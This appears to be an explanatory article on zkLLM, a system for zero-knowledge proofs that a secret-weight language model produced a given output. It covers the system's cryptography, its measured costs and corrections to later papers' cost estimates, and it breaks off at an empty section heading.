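# zkLLM: zero-knowledge proofs of inference for large language models

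## What problem does zkLLM address, and what cryptography does it build on?

zkLLM is a cryptographic system that lets the owner of a large language model prove that an output came from a particular set of weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, while keeping those weights secret. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, described the system and ran it on open models of up to 13 billion parameters. It belongs to a field, zero-knowledge machine learning, that began with much smaller networks for recognising images and speech.

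zkLLM addresses a problem in auditing language models. Sun and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer has released a model on a cloud service, and law enforcement sends it prompts through the API (the interface through which outside software queries a model) to test whether it produces illegal text. The investigators see only the responses, so the developer could send their prompts to a safer model or edit the answers without their knowing. Investigators could rule this out by running the model themselves, but they would need the weights, which the developer treats as intellectual property.

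### The setting

The *prover* owns the model, runs it and produces the proof. The *verifier*, such as a regulator or customer, supplies a prompt and checks the proof. Both know the prompt, the output and the model's architecture, which includes the number of layers, the size of each matrix and the order of operations. Only the prover knows the weights. Before the audit, the prover publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The prover must then prove that the committed weights, used in this architecture on this prompt, give this output.

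zkLLM assumes that the prover may cheat in any way that realistic computing power allows. It assumes that the verifier is "semi-honest", meaning that it reports truthfully whether the proof passed but tries to learn more about the weights from everything it receives. The assumption of truthful reporting matters most to outsiders, because in the protocol as the paper describes it, the verifier picks random numbers during a live exchange with the prover, and anyone who took no part in that exchange has to trust the verifier's report.

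A *zero-knowledge proof* is a proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth. Cryptographers ask for these properties:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts. (zkLLM allows a tiny chance of failure here.)
- *Soundness*: the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever the prover tries.
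- *Zero-knowledge*: somebody who has the output but not the weights could fake a transcript of the exchange that no feasible test can tell from a real one. If such a fake is possible without the weights, a real transcript cannot be giving them away.

The last property covers only the proof, so a verifier who sends many prompts still learns whatever the outputs reveal, as any API customer does.

### A forward pass in whole numbers

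A *forward pass* is one run of a model over a whole sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text. A transformer, the standard design for language models, turns each token into a row of numbers, stacks the rows into a matrix X and sends X through a series of similar layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens. It multiplies X by three weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

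softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is a constant of the architecture. The matrix QKᵀ holds a score for each pair of tokens. Softmax works along each row and replaces the score zᵢ with exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so that the row becomes positive numbers adding up to 1. A layer runs several of these attention "heads" side by side and joins their results with another matrix product. A small feed-forward network follows: more matrix products, with an activation function in between (a curve such as GELU that bends each number separately). Normalisation steps rescale each row by a measure of its spread. After the last layer, a final matrix product and softmax give a probability for every possible next token.

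Most of this is matrix multiplication, which consists of additions and multiplications. The exponentials, divisions, square roots and roundings, called *non-arithmetic operations*, cause most of the difficulty.

zkLLM's proof does all its arithmetic in a *finite field*, here the integers modulo a large prime p. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1. Every sum and product is exact, and polynomials have the properties the proof needs. But because 3 × 5 = 1, "one third" in this field is 5, which is algebraically consistent but useless as an approximation of 0.333. Ordinary division, rounding and the exponential function have no direct counterpart in the field.

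A finite field cannot represent real-valued weights directly, so zkLLM uses a *fixed-point version* of the model, in which every real number is scaled and rounded to an integer. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues multiply by 2¹⁶ = 65,536, which turns a weight of 0.1 into 6,554. The product of two scaled numbers is scaled twice, so the computation has to divide by 65,536 and round before the numbers grow too large. The proof covers this integer model, not the floating-point model a developer would normally serve.

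### Sumcheck

A verifier cannot redo the matrix products because it lacks the weights, and the proof is meant to spare it that work anyway. *Sumcheck*, an interactive protocol from 1990, reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one random point.

To use it, the prover has to turn tables of numbers into polynomials. Take the table 1, 1, 3, 6 and label the positions in binary: 00, 01, 10, 11. Exactly one polynomial in two variables gives the right entry at each label while using neither variable to a power above the first:

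f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂

This is the *multilinear extension* of the table. It matches the table at the four 0/1 inputs and also has a value everywhere else, such as f(4, 5) = 69. In the same way, a matrix with 2²⁴ entries becomes a polynomial in 24 variables.

The extra values are useful because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/p (the Schwartz-Zippel lemma). Changing one entry of a table changes its extension almost everywhere, so the verifier can compare two tables at one random point instead of comparing every entry, provided that it picks the point after the prover has fixed the tables. zkLLM's field has about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so for a polynomial of degree 24 the chance of missing a difference is below 2⁻²⁴⁹.

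Now suppose the prover claims that the four entries sum to 11.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open and sums over the second: f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 7X + 2. It sends this line. The verifier evaluates it at 0 and 1 and checks that 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 4, and computes 7 × 4 + 2 = 30. The claim is now that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 30.
3. The prover sends f(4, Y) = 12Y + 9. The verifier checks that 9 + 21 = 30.
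4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and gets 12 × 5 + 9 = 69. It evaluates f(4, 5) = 1 + 8 + 60 = 69 and accepts.

If the prover claims 12 instead, the correct line 7X + 2 fails the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 8X + 2, which passes (2 + 10 = 12). Two different lines cross at most once, here at X = 0. When the verifier picks 4, the prover's line gives 34 but the true value is 30, so the prover has to send another false line. The line 16Y + 9 passes the next check, since 9 + 25 = 34. The verifier picks 5, gets 89 from this line, computes f(4, 5) = 69 and rejects the claim. A false claim passes only if one of the verifier's random numbers falls where the true and false lines cross. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) gives a general bound of nd/p on the probability that a false claim passes, for n variables and degree d. The exchange takes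 only n rounds, although the sum has 2ⁿ terms.

Matrix products fit this mould because every entry of C = AB is itself a sum. Write a tilde for the multilinear extension. For points u and v that the verifier picks at random,

C̃(u, v) = Σᵢ Ã(u, i) B̃(i, v)

with i running over the binary labels of the dimension that A and B share. Sumcheck turns the claim about C at one point into a claim about A at one point and a claim about B at one point. Say B is a weight matrix and A is the output of the layer before. Then the claim about A becomes the thing to prove for that earlier layer, and the argument runs backwards through the network until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, name this match with layered networks as the reason so many systems in the field use sumcheck.

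Two problems remain when the weights are secret. First, the prover's messages leak information. For example, the 2 in 7X + 2 is the sum of the first two table entries. zkLLM prevents this by using known variants of sumcheck that mask the messages with little overhead. Second, the verifier evaluated f(4, 5) itself in the last step, which it cannot do for a weight matrix it has never seen.

### Committing to the weights

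The commitment fills that second gap. zkLLM takes its scheme from Hyrax, a proof system that Wahby, Tzialla and colleagues presented in *Doubly-efficient zkSNARKs without trusted setup* (2018), and Hyrax in turn builds on the older Pedersen commitment. The ingredients are a group of p elements on an elliptic curve and some public elements g₁, …, gₘ and h of that group. To commit to the numbers w₁, …, wₘ, the prover picks a random r and publishes

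C = g₁^w₁ · … · gₘ^wₘ · h^r

Because r is random, C is equally likely to be any element of the group whatever the weights are, so even an opponent with unlimited computing power can learn nothing about the weights from C. The guarantee against swapping the weights later is weaker because it depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem (given g and gˣ, find x). A prover who found a second list of numbers with the same C would have solved a case of this problem, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on ordinary computers at this size.

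The scheme needs no trusted setup. Some other schemes derive their public values from a secret number, and whoever keeps that number can forge proofs, so users have to trust that somebody destroyed it. Here anyone can generate the group elements openly at random, so a regulator and a developer with opposed interests don't have to agree on whom to trust with a secret.

Hyrax also keeps the commitment small. The prover arranges the D entries of a tensor in a square and commits to each row, which takes √D group elements. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries and needs 4,096 group elements. *Hyrax Commitments*, a technical note on the scheme, explains how the prover then proves the value of the multilinear extension at the verifier's random point. Multiplying Pedersen commitments adds the committed values, so the verifier can combine the row commitments into a commitment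 to one weighted sum of rows, and the prover has to prove only a single dot product. The proof size grows with the logarithm of D, and the verifier's work grows with √D.

Every later proof refers to the same commitment, so a developer who switched weights between prompts would fail the check.

### What earlier systems could do

Most of these parts existed before zkLLM. In 2017, Ghodsi and colleagues used sumcheck to check an untrusted cloud server's work on three- and four-layer networks that recognised handwritten digits and speech. The client knew the weights, so the proof did not need to hide anything, and the only activation function inside the networks was squaring, which is multiplication. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) kept the weights secret and scaled to VGG16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters, taking 88.3 seconds per proof.

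*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) instead used an off-the-shelf proof system and handled non-arithmetic steps with lookup arguments, which prove that every entry of a secret list appears in a public table. It produced the first zero-knowledge proof of inference for a classifier at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The model had 79% top-5 accuracy (the right label was among its five best guesses), and a proof took about 41 minutes. The паper also assumed less trust than zkLLM does, since either party may be malicious in its setting, as noted in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a review of cryptographic model certification.

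An image classifier applies softmax only once, after the last layer, so Ghodsi and colleagues had the server send the client the inputs to softmax and let the client compute it. Kang and colleagues also stopped just before softmax. This doesn't work for a transformer, which applies softmax in every attention head of every layer and uses the results in later layers. Sending the client those inputs would expose internal values that depend on the secret weights.

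A plain lookup table does not help either, because each softmax output depends on the whole row of scores. For a row of 2,048 scores with 2¹⁶ possible values each, the table would need 2³²⁷⁶⁸ entries.

The size of large language models also makes their inference hard to prove. A 13-billion-parameter model is nearly 900 times larger than VGG16, and general-purpose proof systems make poor use of the parallel hardware that runs such models. Sun and colleagues credit zkML, their name for the system from Kang's group, with the first zero-knowledge proof for the language model GPT-2, but on their machine it ran out of memory for models larger than GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. zkLLM adds tlookup, a lookup argument designed to run in parallel on a GPU, and zkAttn, a protocol for the attention step.

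### Origin and purpose

Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo posted the paper on 24 April 2024 and published it that October at ACM CCS, a computer security conference. They motivate it with legal pressure, citing the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft and President Biden's executive order on AI, both from late 2023. The three had already written a paper on proofs of training, *zkDL*, with Tonghe Bai. *zkDL* gives the same reason for such proofs, that outsiders need to check models whose developers will not make them public.

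Much of the interest in zkLLM came from the Web3 and blockchain community, but the system "was originally designed for AI regulations", Sun writes in an undated notice, *Message for the Web3/Blockchain Community Regarding zkLLM*. Sun gives no assurance that it would pass a security audit, and advises anyone who wants to use it to write their own implementation, starting from tensors over the finite field.

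Sun has also left this line of work. According to the project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, the project ended after more than a year, mainly because the remaining tasks were too much for one person with a few collaborators. These included adapting models to fixed-point arithmetic and building a version of the PyTorch library that works over finite fields. Sun adds that the cryptography still requires far more computing resources than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and that closing the gap would take "revolutionary advancements in cryptography".

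## How does zkLLM prove each step of a transformer?

The matrix products in a forward pass can be proved efficiently with sumcheck. zkLLM turns the non-arithmetic operations into lookups in public tables, and most of its design is aimed at keeping those tables small.

### Matrix products

Suppose A has m rows and n columns, and B has n rows and p columns (p is a width in this subsection and the prime everywhere else). To check that C = AB, the verifier picks random points u and v, and the prover has to justify one value, C̃(u, v). The prover takes a weighted sum of A's rows, with weights that depend on u, to get a list of n numbers. It does the same with B's columns, using weights that depend on v. The claim is then that C̃(u, v) equals the dot product of the two lists, which sumcheck verifies in about log₂ n rounds.

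The collapsing accounts for most of the prover's work, so the prover does O(mn + np) work, while ordinary multiplication takes mnp steps. For 2,048 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that is about 25 million steps for the prover and 34 billion for ordinary multiplication.

This protocol comes from Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013). An older check, by Freivalds, requires no extra work from the prover: the verifier multiplies both sides of C = AB by a random vector and compares the results. But the verifier needs to hold every matrix, including the intermediate ones in a long calculation. In Thaler's protocol, the prover doesn't need to send the intermediate matrices. In a language model, those matrices depend on the secret weights, so Freivalds' check would be unsuitable.

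### tlookup

*SoK* (Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues), a survey of lookup arguments, lists range checks and comparisons as typical uses of checking a secret list against a public table. The condition "x is between 0 and 65,535" is awkward to express with additions and multiplications in a finite field, but easy to express as "x is in this table".

tlookup relies on an identity that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, now known as logUp. Let S be the secret list, with D entries, and T the table, with N different entries. Every entry of S is in T exactly when there are numbers m₁, …, m_N such that

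Σᵢ 1/(X + Sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X + Tⱼ)

holds as an identity between functions of X. If every entry is in the table, the prover finds mⱼ by counting how often Tⱼ occurs in S. If S contains some value s that is missing from the table, the left side has a term that blows up at X = −s. Nothing on the right blows up there, so no choice of m can make the two sides equal.

The list also has to be shorter than the prime p. Otherwise a cheating prover could include p copies of a bad value, whose terms add up to p/(X + s) = 0. The zkLLM paper does not state this condition, but with a prime near 2²⁵⁴ no real computation could violate it. The condition matters for systems that use small primes for speed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a later proof system with a 31-bit prime, which needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups for a long sequence and so has to split them into chunks.

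The prover and verifier make their moves in this order:

1. The prover computes m and commits to S and m.
2. The verifier sends a random number β.
3. The prover computes the inverses Aᵢ = 1/(β + Sᵢ) and Bⱼ = 1/(β + Tⱼ), and commits to both lists.
4. The two run a sumcheck, and the prover opens its commitments at the random point where the sumcheck ends.

The verifier uses random weights to combine three claims into that one sumcheck: the Aᵢ have the same sum as the products mⱼBⱼ, every Aᵢ(β + Sᵢ) equals 1, and every Bⱼ(β + Tⱼ) equals 1. All three use only additions and multiplications. The prover does the divisions outside the proof, and the proof checks the results by multiplication.

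A small example modulo 101 has T = (0, 1, 2, 3) and S = (1, 3, 3, 1). The values 1 and 3 each occur twice in S, so m = (0, 2, 0, 2). If the verifier picks β = 5, then 1/(5 + 1) = 17, because 6 × 17 = 102 = 1, and 1/(5 + 3) = 38. The left side is 17 + 38 + 38 + 17 = 110 = 9. The right side is 2 × 17 + 2 × 38 = 110 = 9, so they agree.

If 7 replaces the last 1, the left side becomes 17 + 38 + 38 + 59 = 152 = 51, since 1/(5 + 7) = 59, while the right side is still 9. A prover who could choose m after seeing β could bring the right side to 51 with m = (53, 0, 0, 0), but it had to commit to m beforehand. The two sides involve five different values (0, 1, 2, 3 and 7), so their difference is a fraction whose numerator has degree at most 4. Whatever m the prover commits to, at most four values of β out of 101 will let the cheat through.

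The soundness proof for tlookup applies this argument to full-size tensors and tables, and also accounts for the negligible chances of breaking the commitment or passing the sumcheck with a false claim. Sun and colleagues put the chance that a random β lets a cheating prover pass on the order of ND/p. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix of attention scores and a table of 65,536 entries, that is about 2⁻²¹⁶. An honest prover can also fail if β equals −Sᵢ for some i, which forces a division by zero. This accounts for zkLLM's tiny completeness error, and it never happened in the experiments.

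The design suits a GPU because each inverse depends on a single entry, and each round of sumcheck sums terms that separate threads can compute. Sun and colleagues contrast this with lookup arguments based on polynomials in one variable, which must do much of their work in sequence. The prover's time and memory grow in proportion to D if the table is no longer than the list.

tlookup does use the plainest form of logUp, though. Committing to the inverses is expensive, and Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, had already shown how to avoid it, so that m is the only extra list the prover commits to. Their version takes about 43 multiplications per lookup instead of 19. But committing to one number on an elliptic curve costs as much as several hundred multiplications, so they expected at least a tenfold saving for schemes of that kind. zkLLM's commitments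 are of that kind, so it probably left a large saving unused. Solberg's system does use the newer version, also on a GPU.

### From tables to functions

A range check only needs to show that a value is in a table. To prove that y = f(x), the prover must show that the pair (x, y) is a row of a two-column table of inputs and outputs. zkLLM combines each pair into one number. After the prover has committed to its inputs and outputs, the verifier picks a random α, and both sides replace every pair (x, y) with x + αy, in the secret list and in the table. tlookup then runs on the combined numbers. Because Pedersen commitments are additive, the verifier can derive the commitment to the combined list from the ones it already holds.

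For example, ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. On the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 its table has the rows (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). With α = 10 these become −2, −1, 0 and 11. A prover who claims that ReLU(−1) = 1 gets −1 + 10 = 9, which isn't in the table. A false pair can match any given row for at most one value of α.

In practice ReLU comes right after a matrix product, so zkLLM combines it with the division by the scaling factor γ and the rounding. If the rounded result can take B values, a single table for the whole operation needs Bγ rows. Sun and colleagues instead have the prover split each entry as

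Z = γZ′ + R

where Z′ is the rounded quotient and R is a remainder between −γ/2 and γ/2 − 1. One table with B rows covers ReLU on Z′, and another with γ rows checks the range of R. With γ = 65,536, the entry Z = 200,000 splits into Z′ = 3 and R = 3,392, and the output is 3. If B is also 65,536, the two tables have 131,072 rows between them, where a single table would have about 4.3 billion.

The range check on R forces Z′ to be the correctly rounded quotient, so the rounding error is at most 1/(2γ), or about 0.000008. Without the check, a prover could choose any Z′ and set R to whatever makes the equation true.

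### zkAttn

zkAttn uses two properties of the exponential function to make softmax, which works on whole rows, fit into tables of this kind.

Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves softmax unchanged. So the prover can subtract a shift ẑ from the row, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1 without any division. Leaving the scaling factors aside, the right shift is

ẑ = ln(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

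and each softmax output is then simply exp(zᵢ − ẑ). For the scores 1, 2 and 3, the shift is 3.408. The shifted scores are −2.408, −1.408 and −0.408, and their exponentials are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, which add up to 1. Softmax has become a function of one number at a time, which a table can handle.

The table would still be far too long, and here the second property helps: the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For instance,

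exp(−3.7) = exp(−3) × exp(−0.7) = 0.0498 × 0.4966 = 0.0247

A table with 10 entries for the units and another with 10 for the tenths can replace a single table with 100 entries. Peng and colleagues describe other work on non-linear functions that uses the same method, splitting inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

The whole protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover computes the scores Z = QKᵀ, and the matrix-product sumcheck proves them.
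2. For each row it computes the shift, rounds it to an integer, commits to it and subtracts it from every score in the row.
3. It writes each shifted score, which is zero or negative, as minus a number with K digits.
4. tlookup proves that each digit is in its allowed range and, where the digit has an exponential table, that the prover paired it with the right table entry.
5. The prover multiplies the table entries for each score to get the softmax output, and a sumcheck proves the products.
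6. It adds up each row of outputs, and another tlookup proves that the sum is close enough to 1.
7. A second matrix-product sumcheck proves the multiplication by V.

None of these steps checks the logarithm in the formula for ẑ. Step 6 makes that check unnecessary, because a larger shift makes every output in the row smaller, so up to rounding only one shift gives a sum of 1. The prover can find that shift by any method.

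The input X and the weights are both scaled by 2¹⁶, so Q and K are scaled by 2³² and the scores by 2⁶⁴. Sun and colleagues split each shifted score into five 16-bit digits and use a table of 65,536 entries for each. A single table for all 80 bits would need about 10²⁴ entries. Earlier sumcheck-based systems broke numbers into single bits, which would mean 80 pieces per score instead of 5.

The three lowest digits change the unscaled score by less than 2⁻¹⁶, so their factor in the exponential is within about 0.002% of 1. zkAttn sets this factor to exactly 1 and only checks that the digits are in range. The other two digits hold the whole part of the score and its fraction in steps of 2⁻¹⁶. If any nonzero value of a high digit would make the exponential practically zero, that digit's table returns 1 for the digit 0 and 0 for everything else. Both shortcuts leave more precision for the digits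 in between, because the output's scaling factor is the product of the scaling factors given to the separate tables, and a table that returns only 0 or 1 needs no share of it.

As the protocol is written, each score takes seven lookups, five to check digit ranges and two to check exponentials. One attention head on 2,048 tokens has about 4.2 million scores, so it needs roughly 29 million lookups.

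### The error bound and the row-sum tolerance

zkAttn does not compute softmax exactly. It rounds the shift and the table entries, and it ignores the lowest digits. Sun and colleagues bound the total error in a row, meaning the sum of the absolute differences between the computed outputs and the true ones. Let r be the number of digits that have a real exponential table, n the length of the row, and θ the integer that stands for 1 in the softmax output. With the best choice of the other parameters, the bound is

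ε = O(r · (n/θ)^(1/(r+1)))

So the error grows with the length of the row and shrinks as the output scale gets finer. With r = 2, the error falls only with the cube root of θ, so halving it requires making θ eight times as large. Using fewer, longer digits also reduces the error but requires bigger tables. For the settings in the experiments, the paper reports a total error of about 0.01 and compares it to the rounding error of 16-bit floating-point arithmetic.

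The same ε sets the tolerance in step 6. Even an honestly computed row rarely adds up to exactly θ, so the verifier has to accept any sum between (1 − ε)θ and (1 + ε)θ. A dishonest prover can therefore choose a slightly wrong shift, which multiplies a whole row of attention weights by a common factor. With a tolerance of 0.01, this can make the weights about 1% too large or too small. The prover can't move attention from one token to another beyond the rounding error, because the proof forces it to subtract the same shift from every score in the row. But it can choose a different factor for every row, in every head of every layer.

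It's unclear how much a prover could use this to influence the output. Sun and colleagues bound the error in a single row, but they don't analyse a prover that chooses all the factors together to push the output in some direction. Changes of this size seem unlikely to displace a token with a clear lead, but they might change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In any case, several slightly different computations can pass the check for the same prompt and weights.

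The tolerance results from avoiding division, and other designs don't need it. Solberg's system subtracts the largest score in each row, looks up the exponentials in one table, adds them up, and divides by the sum using a table of reciprocals. It fixes the rounding rule at every step, so only one output passes at each step. Solberg criticises zkLLM for approximating its non-linear functions without specifying such rules.

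### Activation functions and normalisation

The Llama 2 models that zkLLM was tested on use the activation function SwiGLU, which multiplies a number z, a second number z′, and sigmoid(cz) for a constant c. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and it equals the first entry of the softmax of the row (z, 0). zkLLM therefore proves a sigmoid as a two-entry softmax, using zkAttn and its digit tables, and proves the remaining multiplications by sumcheck.

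zkLLM handles GELU the same way, using the approximation z · sigmoid(1.702z). This differs slightly from exact GELU. At z = 1, for example, it gives 0.846 instead of 0.841. A developer whose model uses exact GELU would have to count this among the differences between the served model and the proved one. *NanoZK* (2026), a later system, instead uses 16-bit lookup tables for its activation functions and normalisation.

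Normalisation subtracts the mean of a row (some variants skip this) and divides by the square root of its variance plus a small constant. The mean and variance need only sums and products. For the division, zkLLM uses two successive lookups. The first scales the variance down to a size that fits a table, as in the ReLU example, and the second gives one over the square root directly.

### Chaining the pieces

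zkLLM links the proofs of the separate steps in reverse order, from the output back to the prompt and the weights. In an attention layer, the last operation multiplies the joined heads by a weight matrix. Sumcheck turns the claim about the product into one claim about that weight matrix and one about the heads. Each head is a product of softmax outputs and values V, so the claim about it splits again. The claim about V leads to the layer's input X and the weight matrix that produced V. The softmax outputs lead through the digits and the shift to the scores, from there to Q and K, and from those to X and two more weight matrices. The claims about X become the starting point for the layer below.

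Lookups require additional commitments. The prover never has to commit to the result of a plain matrix product, because the next claim covers it. For zkAttn, however, the prover commits to the scores, shifts, digits, table outputs, softmax outputs and row sums, because it must fix them all before the verifier picks its random numbers.

At the end, the verifier itself evaluates the multilinear extension of the prompt, and the prover opens the commitment to the weights at the random points where the sumchecks ended. The verifier accepts only if every sumcheck and every opening passes. Since all layers have the same structure, the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues note that with commitments batched across layers, communication and the verifier's work could grow only with the square root of the number of layers.

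## What does a zkLLM proof cost, and how do later systems compare?

On LLaMa-2-13B, one of the two largest models in the zkLLM experiments, proving one forward pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on a single GPU, or about 0.4 seconds per token. Two later papers give a figure of 18 days for one long reply, which rests on a misreading of the 803-second measurement.

### The measurements

Sun and colleagues tested eight open models from Meta, six from the OPT family and two from the Llama 2 family. The text came from C4, a large collection of web pages. The prover had one Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, 12 CPU cores and 124.5 GB of main memory. These are the results for six of the models:

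| Model | Commit (s) | Prove (s) | Verify (s) | Proof (kB) | Memory (GB) | Perplexity, original → fixed-point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | 11.8 | 73.9 | 0.342 | 141 | 1.88 | 26.56 → 26.65 |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 | 221 | 0.899 | 147 | 3.71 | 16.07 → 16.12 |
| OPT-6.7B | 654 | 548 | 2.08 | 157 | 15.0 | 12.71 → 12.73 |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 | 713 | 3.71 | 160 | 22.9 | 12.06 → 12.07 |
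| LLaMa-2-7B | 531 | 620 | 2.36 | 183 | 15.5 | 7.036 → 7.049 |
| LLaMa-2-13B | 986 | 803 | 3.95 | 188 | 23.1 | 6.520 → 6.528 |

For LLaMa-2-13B the commitment is 11 MB, while the weights themselves take up about 26 GB in the usual 16-bit format.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 6.5 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens. Converting the models to fixed-point arithmetic raised perplexity by less than 0.1 in every case, so the rounding makes predictions only slightly worse on average. The fixed-point version may still choose a different token at some positions.

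OPT-13B has about 100 times as many parameters as OPT-125M. Committing to its weights takes 108 times as long, but proving takes only about 10 times as long. Sun and colleagues say proving time grows more slowly because the intermediate results differ less in size between models than the weights do, and because the GPU works more efficiently on large tensors.

The paper's text gives rounder figures than its table, but the discrepancies are small and don't affect the main result. The introduction gives a verification time of 1 to 3 seconds, while the table runs from 0.34 to 3.95 seconds. The discussion of the results gives a proof size of about 100 kB, but the smallest proof is 141 kB. It also gives a commitment time of up to 20 minutes, but OPT-13B took just over 21.

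A more important limit is that the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, while Llama 2 also comes in a 70-billion-parameter version. If memory use kept growing at the rate seen between the two smaller Llama models, the 70-billion version would need roughly 90 GB, more than twice what the experiment's A100 had. Scaling up directly would then require more GPUs or a way to hold only part of the model on the GPU at a time.

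### Longer sequences

The table applies to sequences of 2,048 tokens, the longest that OPT models accept. To measure the effect of length, Sun and colleagues timed a single run of zkAttn, the protocol for the attention step, in the first layer of each OPT model on sequences of 128 to 4,096 tokens. They included 4,096 tokens, which exceeds the OPT limit, as a reference point. Proving time depended heavily on sequence length but little on model size.

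This is expected because attention scores every pair of tokens. Doubling the sequence length quadruples the number of scores, so the prover's time and memory for this step also quadruple, while the verifier's time only doubles.

A document of 131,072 tokens is 64 times as long as the sequences in the experiment. It would have 4,096 times as many attention scores, but the matrix products with the weights would have only 64 times as many rows. Attention would therefore take up most of the proving time for long inputs, and the proving time per token at 2,048 tokens would underestimate the time per token for such a document.

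### The comparison with zkML

Sun and colleagues report that zkLLM is about 50 times as fast as zkML, the earlier system from Kang's group, and handles models 10 times as large. But zkML ran out of memory on models larger than GPT-2, so for those models the comparison uses measured times for zkLLM and estimated times for zkML.

The hardware may also explain part of the speedup. Sun and colleagues ran both systems on identical machines, but they don't say whether zkML used the GPU. If it ran only on the 12 CPU cores, some of the speedup came from moving the work to a GPU, and it's unclear how much the new protocols contributed. Sun and colleagues credit both the protocols and the GPU implementation, but they report no experiment that separates the two. Using a GPU well was one of the design's aims, so it would be unfair to discount this part of the gain entirely. Still, the factor of 50 compares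 two complete systems, and the gap might be much smaller if someone rewrote zkML for GPUs.

### Cost per pass and cost per token

A language model writes one token at a time, running once for each new token. Once the reply exists, the prover can run the model a single time on the prompt and reply together, because one forward pass gives the model's prediction at every position. A proof that takes 803 seconds and covers 2,048 positions averages about 0.39 seconds per token.

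*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that uses fingerprints of a model's internal values and takes less computation than zkLLM. Its estimate for zkLLM is very different: a 2,000-token reply from LLaMa-2-13B would take about 23 days to commit and then 18 days to validate. These figures are 986 seconds and 803 seconds, each multiplied by 2,000.

The 23-day figure is a mistake, because the 986 seconds are for committing to the weights, which happens once per model. The 18-day figure is based on generating a new proof over a full-length sequence for every token of the reply, which would make sense only if someone had to check each token before the model wrote the next one. Ong and colleagues also describe the 803 seconds as validation time, but that is the proving time, and verification takes about 4 seconds.

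*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), another proposal for checking inference without a full proof, repeats the estimate and credits it to *TOPLOC*. *DiFR* correctly describes the 803 seconds as the proving time for a forward pass, but then treats it as the time per token. Yet both papers' own methods rely on the single-pass shortcut, where the verifier reruns the model over the whole reply at once. With the same shortcut, a zkLLM proof for a 2,000-token reply to a very short prompt would take a little over 13 minutes, plus 16 minutes of committing, which the prover only has to do once.

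That corrected figure needs a qualification, since zkLLM doesn't specify how to prove a generated reply. Sun and colleagues mention that a language model samples its reply from the probabilities after the last layer, but they give no protocol for proving the choice of a token. They ran their experiments on existing web text, so the models didn't have to generate anything.

To cover a whole reply with one forward pass, the prover would also have to show that each token follows from the prediction at the position before it. If the model always picks the most likely token, a 2,000-token reply requires about 64 million comparisons, because Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. This is about 15 times the number of attention scores in a single head, but LLaMa-2-13B has 1,600 heads, so the extra work would probably be small. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities,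 as most services allow, the prover would also have to show that it didn't choose the random numbers to suit itself.

The figure of 0.39 seconds per token also assumes a full sequence. The prover has to open its commitments to all the weights even if the prompt and reply total only 20 tokens, so short exchanges take much more proving time per token.

### Overhead against ordinary inference

Sun and colleagues don't report how long the same forward pass takes without a proof, but we can estimate it roughly. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 13 billion parameters performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations on 2,048 tokens. An A100 can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. At half that speed, the pass would take about a third of a second, and the proof takes roughly 2,400 times as long.

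The factor is lower when proving is compared with generating a reply, because generating tokens one at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than processing a finished text. Karvonen and colleagues put the difference at 3 to 5 times in practice. On that basis, proving a reply with zkLLM takes about 500 to 800 times as much GPU time as generating it.

Both estimates fall within Ong and colleagues' range for zero-knowledge proofs in general, 100 to 10,000 times the original computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,000 times or more as typical for SNARKs, a class of short non-interactive proofs. It cites zkLLM's 15 minutes as an unacceptable delay, because a service makes a very large number of predictions and users expect each one almost at once. This is a strong objection to proving every reply while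 the user waits, but a weaker one to the audit that Sun and colleagues had in mind, where an investigator might send a few hundred prompts and could wait days for the proofs.

### Later systems

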